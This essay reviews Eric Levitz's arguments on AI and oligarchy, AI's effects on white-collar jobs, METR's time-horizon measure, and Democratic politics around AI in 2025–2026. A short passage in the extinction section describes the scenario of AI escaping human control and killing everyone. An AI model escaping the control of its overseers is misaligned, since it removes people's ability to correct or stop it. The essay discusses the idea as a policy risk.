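Owning capital would protect people even if their labor became worthless, because shareholders get paid without working. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* distinguishes between redistributing AI companies' income after they earn it and giving the public a share of ownership in advance. If Levitz is right about bargaining power, there is a good case for sharing ownership early. Workers can demand shares while companies still need their labor, but taxing the owners later would depend on what the owners allow.

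Such a plan reached Congress in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune (2026) described its aim as giving Americans half of the biggest AI companies. The companies would make a one-time transfer of shares to a public fund, and the government would also get votes and seats on the companies' boards. According to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, Norway built its fund from oil revenue, while Sanders would take shares from private companies, which may not be legally or politically possible in the United States.

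An annual payout of 4 percent would give each American about $120 for every trillion dollars of shares in the fund. The fund could replace wages only if AI companies came to dominate the economy. Levitz fears that situation, so the fund would work somewhat like insurance. The coverage would be incomplete, because some of the gains could go to landlords, energy companies and others whose shares the public would not own.

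Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises a different objection, warning that public ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest," though it does not reject the plan outright. A government that pays its citizens out of OpenAI's profits may hesitate to pass a safety law that would reduce those profits. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the plan against skeptics of AI and opponents of public ownership. Governments already depend on taxes from companies they regulate, so the conflict of interest is not new, although owning half of a company's stock would make it much larger.

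The fund would also give a lot of power to whoever ran the government. Hadshar worries about government oversight of AI companies for the same reason, since it could stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Shares protect the public only if the government respects them, so wider ownership depends on Levitz's third remedy, accountable government. The prospect of AGI also complicates his defense of Sweden's model against Sunkara, because unions would have little to bargain with if AGI made labor worthless.

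### Extinction and the timing of AGI

Levitz calls oligarchy the most likely AI apocalypse. That makes it more likely, in his view, than what people usually mean by the term, which is that AI escapes human control and kills everyone. His scenario assumes that AI does what its owners want. Drago and Laine are more cautious, writing that humans will probably control the most powerful organizations "at least for a while." If the owners lost control, they would be as helpless as everyone else, and it would not matter how widely a country had distributed shares in their companies.

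The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. People who fear extinction may want a few closely guarded laboratories to build the most powerful AI, which people who fear oligarchy have reason to oppose. Drago and Laine propose avoiding this conflict by making the world more resistant to AI catastrophes, for instance through better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that governments have less reason to centralize control.

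Within a year of Levitz's article, far more people were discussing extinction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 100 million views. According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The size of Coxon's audience is a reason for politicians to take the subject seriously, but it is not evidence that Levitz ranked the two dangers wrongly.

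Levitz's argument is about what would follow from AGI, so it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The timing matters much more for his remedies, because rebuilding unions or reforming a government takes a long time. In April 2025, Drago and Laine saw "a very real chance" that AGI would arrive within a few years. Levitz's Vox article *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (March 2026) was more reassuring about jobs. That reassurance is consistent with his warning about oligarchy, because a disaster can be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen soon.

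## White-collar jobs and the voter backlash to AI

Levitz wrote *4 reasons why AI (probably) won't take your job* after a frightening few weeks for office workers. In early February 2026, the AI executive Matt Shumer posted an essay on X telling white-collar workers to be afraid. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *The week the AI scare turned real* that it was one of several "viral doomsday essays" that seemed to be coming true by the end of the month.

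Levitz had made the case for alarm in earlier essays, including one headlined "AI's threat to white-collar jobs just got more real." The case starts from the fact that AI models increasingly help build other AI models. If they can automate that work, each generation should arrive sooner and do more than the last. The most alarmed forecasters expected unemployment to reach 20 percent by the end of 2027 and nearly all office work to disappear within a decade. In his Vox article of 5 March, Levitz called the threat "worth taking seriously" but thought the forecasters were much too certain.

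### Why office workers might keep their jobs

Levitz begins by noting that the job losses expected from AI had not appeared. By late 2024 AI could already write code, research reports and advertising copy, yet US unemployment stayed near 4 percent for more than a year afterward. Job postings for software developers rose in the year before the article. Customer service employment fell 10 percent from 2023 to 2024, then held steady near its pre-pandemic level.

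Employers did not seem to be planning large cuts either. In a December survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 92 percent of chief executives said they would increase their headcount. Executives have reasons to sound optimistic, so Levitz also cites a study of 12,000 European businesses. Those that adopted AI raised their labor productivity by 4 percent and did not cut staff. This is better evidence because it records what companies did, though they were using older and weaker AI.

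His explanation is that workers are worth employing if they add something to a machine's work, even if the machine outperforms them. AI translates faster and more cheaply than any person, but a translator can still fix its clumsy idioms and catch errors that might get a client sued. Customers also buy more translation when it's cheaper. Since ChatGPT came out, the number of translators has grown in the European Union and stayed roughly level in the United States.

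Demand has to grow a great deal for this to work. Suppose a translator charges $50 an hour and takes 10 hours to translate a manual. If AI writes the first draft and the translator corrects it in 2 hours, the price falls from $500 to $100, and customers must order five times as many manuals to keep the same number of translators busy. People may well want five times as much translation, but probably not five times as many tax returns. Levitz concedes that greater efficiency is likely to eliminate jobs in fields such as tax advice and contract review.

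Some evidence from outside translation supports his optimism so far. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes work by Johnston and Makridis (2026), who compared the same industry in different states. An oil business in Texas, for example, relies more on coders and marketers than one in Oklahoma, which makes it more exposed to AI. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher.

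Levitz also thinks customers will pay extra for some things because a person does them. Hotels still hire pianists more than a century after the invention of the player piano, and 67,500 Americans work as travel agents although anyone can book a trip online. But the United States had more than 100,000 travel agents in 2000, so an occupation can survive and still lose many of its jobs. Levitz doesn't expect this preference to prevent a jobs crisis by itself, since few people care whether a person processed their insurance claim.

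Workers who keep their jobs could still lose much of their pay, which employment figures would not show. Levitz warns that programmers' bargaining power may collapse if anyone who can write plain English can make software.

### Interest rates and junior hiring

Two sets of figures did look bad for office workers. Between November 2022 and January 2026, America's main white-collar industries cut their staff by 1.9 percent, although they usually grow outside recessions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations remained stable.

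In November 2025, Levitz's article "The most likely AI apocalypse" gave AI more of the blame for weak junior hiring. By March he thought the main cause was probably the Federal Reserve. Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, which hurts technology, finance and professional services more than most industries. Companies under strain often stop hiring junior staff first. AI is also best at the work these industries do, so the effects of a rate increase could look much like automation in the data.

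The timing supports Levitz. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, and white-collar job postings started to fall a little over a month later, about six months before ChatGPT was released. Postings fell fastest in 2023, but even at the end of that year, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses said they planned to use AI in the next six months.

Levitz takes this point from Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which has an interest in finding that AI is not to blame. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022.

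The later dates fit the theory less well. Levitz writes that postings stopped falling when the Fed paused its increases in 2024 and recovered when it began cutting rates in 2025, but the last increase was in July 2023 and the first cut was in September 2024. This doesn't refute the theory, because companies take time to respond to interest rates.

A more serious problem for the interest-rate explanation is that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* controls for shocks to individual firms. If high interest rates strain a hospital that employs both young programmers and young nurses, that could explain why it hires fewer people, but not by itself why the number of programmers falls relative to the number of nurses. The paper also reports similar results when technology firms are excluded, and it finds that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it.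 Interest rates could still explain some of the gap if struggling employers cancel software projects before they cut anything else.

In August 2026 the same three economists reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. If high interest rates had been the main cause, the gap should have been closing by then, almost two years after the first cut. The most likely explanation is that interest rates started the decline in white-collar hiring and AI has since made it harder for young people to get those jobs. The evidence better supports Levitz on the labor market as a whole, as the title of the August paper begins "No Widespread Displacement."

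One study seems to contradict the finding about young workers. According to Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. They used a government survey with a much smaller sample than the payroll records behind *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, so it is hard to use for studying a narrow age group. Unemployment by occupation can also miss the people most affected, because a graduate who has never found a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer.

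### METR's time horizon

Levitz accepts that his other arguments may matter little if AI is improving exponentially. He compares this to an epidemic in which 64 infections, doubling every two days, become 2.1 million in a month. The small initial count is no guide to the later total, and today's employment figures might likewise be of very little use for predicting employment in 2030.

Levitz thinks the evidence for exponential progress rests largely on one measure, the time horizon published by the research institute METR. METR gives human engineers a set of mostly coding tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When he wrote, the figure for the latest Claude model was 14.5 hours. Claude would still fail about half of the tasks that long, so the figure doesn't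 mean it could replace an engineer for 14.5 hours.

Levitz takes his criticisms of METR from Nathan Witkin of New York University. The tasks are simpler than real work because the environment doesn't change while the model is working, nobody else is involved, and METR left out most tasks in which a single mistake could ruin the outcome. As of 2025, the human completion times came from only 140 people, recruited mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. Many worked outside their specialty on the harder tasks, and METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. About a third of the tasks had solutions on the internet, which the models might have memorized.

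These are good reasons to doubt the 14.5-hour figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that growth was exponential. If specialists would have finished every task in half the time, the true horizon would be 7.25 hours, but every earlier figure would also be half as large, so the doubling time would be the same.

Witkin's point about specialists suggests that the error may be worse for long tasks. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but are double the true time for tasks it lists as 8 hours and four times the true time for tasks it lists as 64 hours. When the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 and then to 64, the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16. Progress would be slower than METR thought, because the true horizon doubles twice in the time the measured one doubles three times, but it would still be exponential.

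The objection about simple tasks is harder to dismiss, because progress on neat problems may not carry over to ordinary office work. Levitz thinks progress doesn't look very exponential in METR's results on its "messiest" tasks. METR reported those results as success rates, which can't grow exponentially for long because they can't exceed 100 percent. In its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR concluded that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar pace.

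Levitz adds that even a real exponential trend might not last, because technologies often improve quickly for a while and then stall. But he admits that linear progress might be enough to make many office workers much less valuable.

### Should Democrats run against AI?

Levitz wrote about the politics of AI two months before his article on jobs, in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025), also circulated as *What the public really thinks about AI*. He was responding to a Politico report in which Democratic lawmakers and strategists urged the party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI." They thought the issue could unite factory and office workers, and that Trump was too close to the technology industry to compete with them on it.

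In November 2025 Democrats won several elections in which candidates had talked about data centers and electricity bills, and some in the party believed these wins showed how to campaign on AI. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* called them the "first concrete proof" that an anti-AI message was powerful, and Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* observed that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI. But Democrats did well that month with all kinds of messages. Showing that this one helped would require evidence that candidates who used it did better than similar candidates who did not.

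Levitz agrees that voters are worried. In a Pew poll, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent preferred keeping rules on safety and data security to developing AI as fast as possible, and 9 percent preferred the opposite.

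But other polls suggest that people have mixed feelings about AI. David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, found that 40.1 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI and 35.6 percent were pessimistic. In a poll by Navigator, a left-leaning firm, 49 percent had a favorable view and 41 percent had an unfavorable one. Gallup found that 79 percent thought it was important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and 56 percent wanted the government to spend more on AI research. A party that opposed AI without reservations could hardly satisfy these voters.

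The disagreement is partly about how to read the same poll. In Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, the liberal commentator Josh Marshall noted that fewer than 20 percent of Americans in a Pew poll expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and joked that it was barely more popular than child molesters. Levitz replied that only 35 percent expected a negative effect. He was right that this is not hatred, but twice as many people expected a negative effect as a positive one.

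His better argument is that few voters cared much about AI. Only 7 percent in the Navigator survey named it among their top five issues, and 75 percent had heard little or nothing about new data centers in their communities. When the Associated Press and NORC asked people to name five priorities for the government, 3 percent mentioned anything to do with technology. Someone who dislikes AI but votes on grocery prices won't switch parties because a candidate promises to be tough on AI.

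Shor's account of the 2016 election suggests that campaigns can make an issue such as immigration matter more to voters by talking about it. If so, AI may rank low only because neither party has campaigned on it yet. To gain from campaigning on AI, Democrats would still need voters to trust them more than Republicans on it, and they would have less time for issues people already care about.

### The 2026 campaign

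For much of 2026, AI remained a minor issue for voters. In May, *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited a survey by Shor in which AI ranked 29th among Americans' concerns. The post noted that Americans had disliked social media for ten years without much political action. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) also treated AI as a low priority for most voters, apart from the link between data centers and electricity costs.

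However, a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Brookings, found new pessimism about AI and demand for regulation in both parties. Voters still seemed to want limits on AI more than a halt to it. A poll for the magazine The Argument found that they opposed banning automation in most industries, though not in software engineering or manufacturing.

The magazine described these as the two industries already most exposed to AI, which suggests opinion may harden as the threat becomes real. Its political data director compared this with abortion, where the polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Levitz had similarly written in December that mass unemployment or a financial crash caused by overbuilding data centers would surely increase the backlash.

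Even then, Democrats might gain less than the strategists hoped. Bove (2026) reports in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* that the counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, so many of the office workers with the most to fear live where the party already wins. An anti-AI campaign could raise turnout there or keep those voters from leaving the party, but that is different from winning over new ones.

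The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, drew the most attention from the AI industry. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who had sponsored an AI safety law. Yildirim (2026) reported in *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* on 23 June, the day of the vote, that outside groups had spent more than $40 million on the race. More than $26 million of that went on ads, the second-highest total for a House primary in recent history.

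This shows how much interest groups cared about the seat, but it is poor evidence about voters. The eight candidates included John F. Kennedy's grandson and a well-known anti-Trump lawyer, and people had many reasons to choose one over another. The voters were also all Manhattan Democrats, whereas Levitz was asking whether opposition to AI could win over the country.

The November midterms are also hard to interpret because Democrats attacked data centers as part of a broader campaign about the cost of living, so a vote against high electricity bills could look like a vote against AI. The party did not agree on a message either. Futurism (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that strategists had told candidates not to antagonize pro-AI interests.

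By late summer more Democrats were ready to take that risk. In September Semafor's *Americana* (2026) described the party as rapidly "entering attack mode against AI," with new groups including a political action committee founded by veterans of the Sanders and Harris campaigns. But few leading Democrats wanted to stop the technology. When Axios (2026) asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates in August whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," only one answered directly. Their caution is consistent with Levitz's view that voters want AI regulated but not rejected altogether.

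### Does the left dismiss AI?

Progressives were also arguing about whether they took AI seriously enough. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) claimed in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had decided to hate, mock and ignore the technology, leaving others to debate its future. Bracy agreed from the progressive side, in *The Critics are Right*, that the left risked losing the political battle. As she summarized the charge, people who call AI "fancy autocomplete" make themselves irrelevant to a public that considers it revolutionary.

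The charge doesn't fit everyone on the left. Representative Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas, warned in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) of unemployment as bad as in the Great Depression and proposed a mass employment program. People can also doubt that AI will cause human extinction without thinking it is useless. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear of it may help a movement against big technology companies. Cooper (2026), in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, is hostile to speculation about extinction.

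In his articles, Levitz takes AI's abilities seriously. In March 2026 he described chatbots as "hyperproductive polymaths" and wanted governments to prepare for sudden rises in unemployment. His doubts are about how quickly employers will replace people and how fast the models will improve. He also gave four reasons why AI might not take his job, which suggests he sees it as more than autocomplete.
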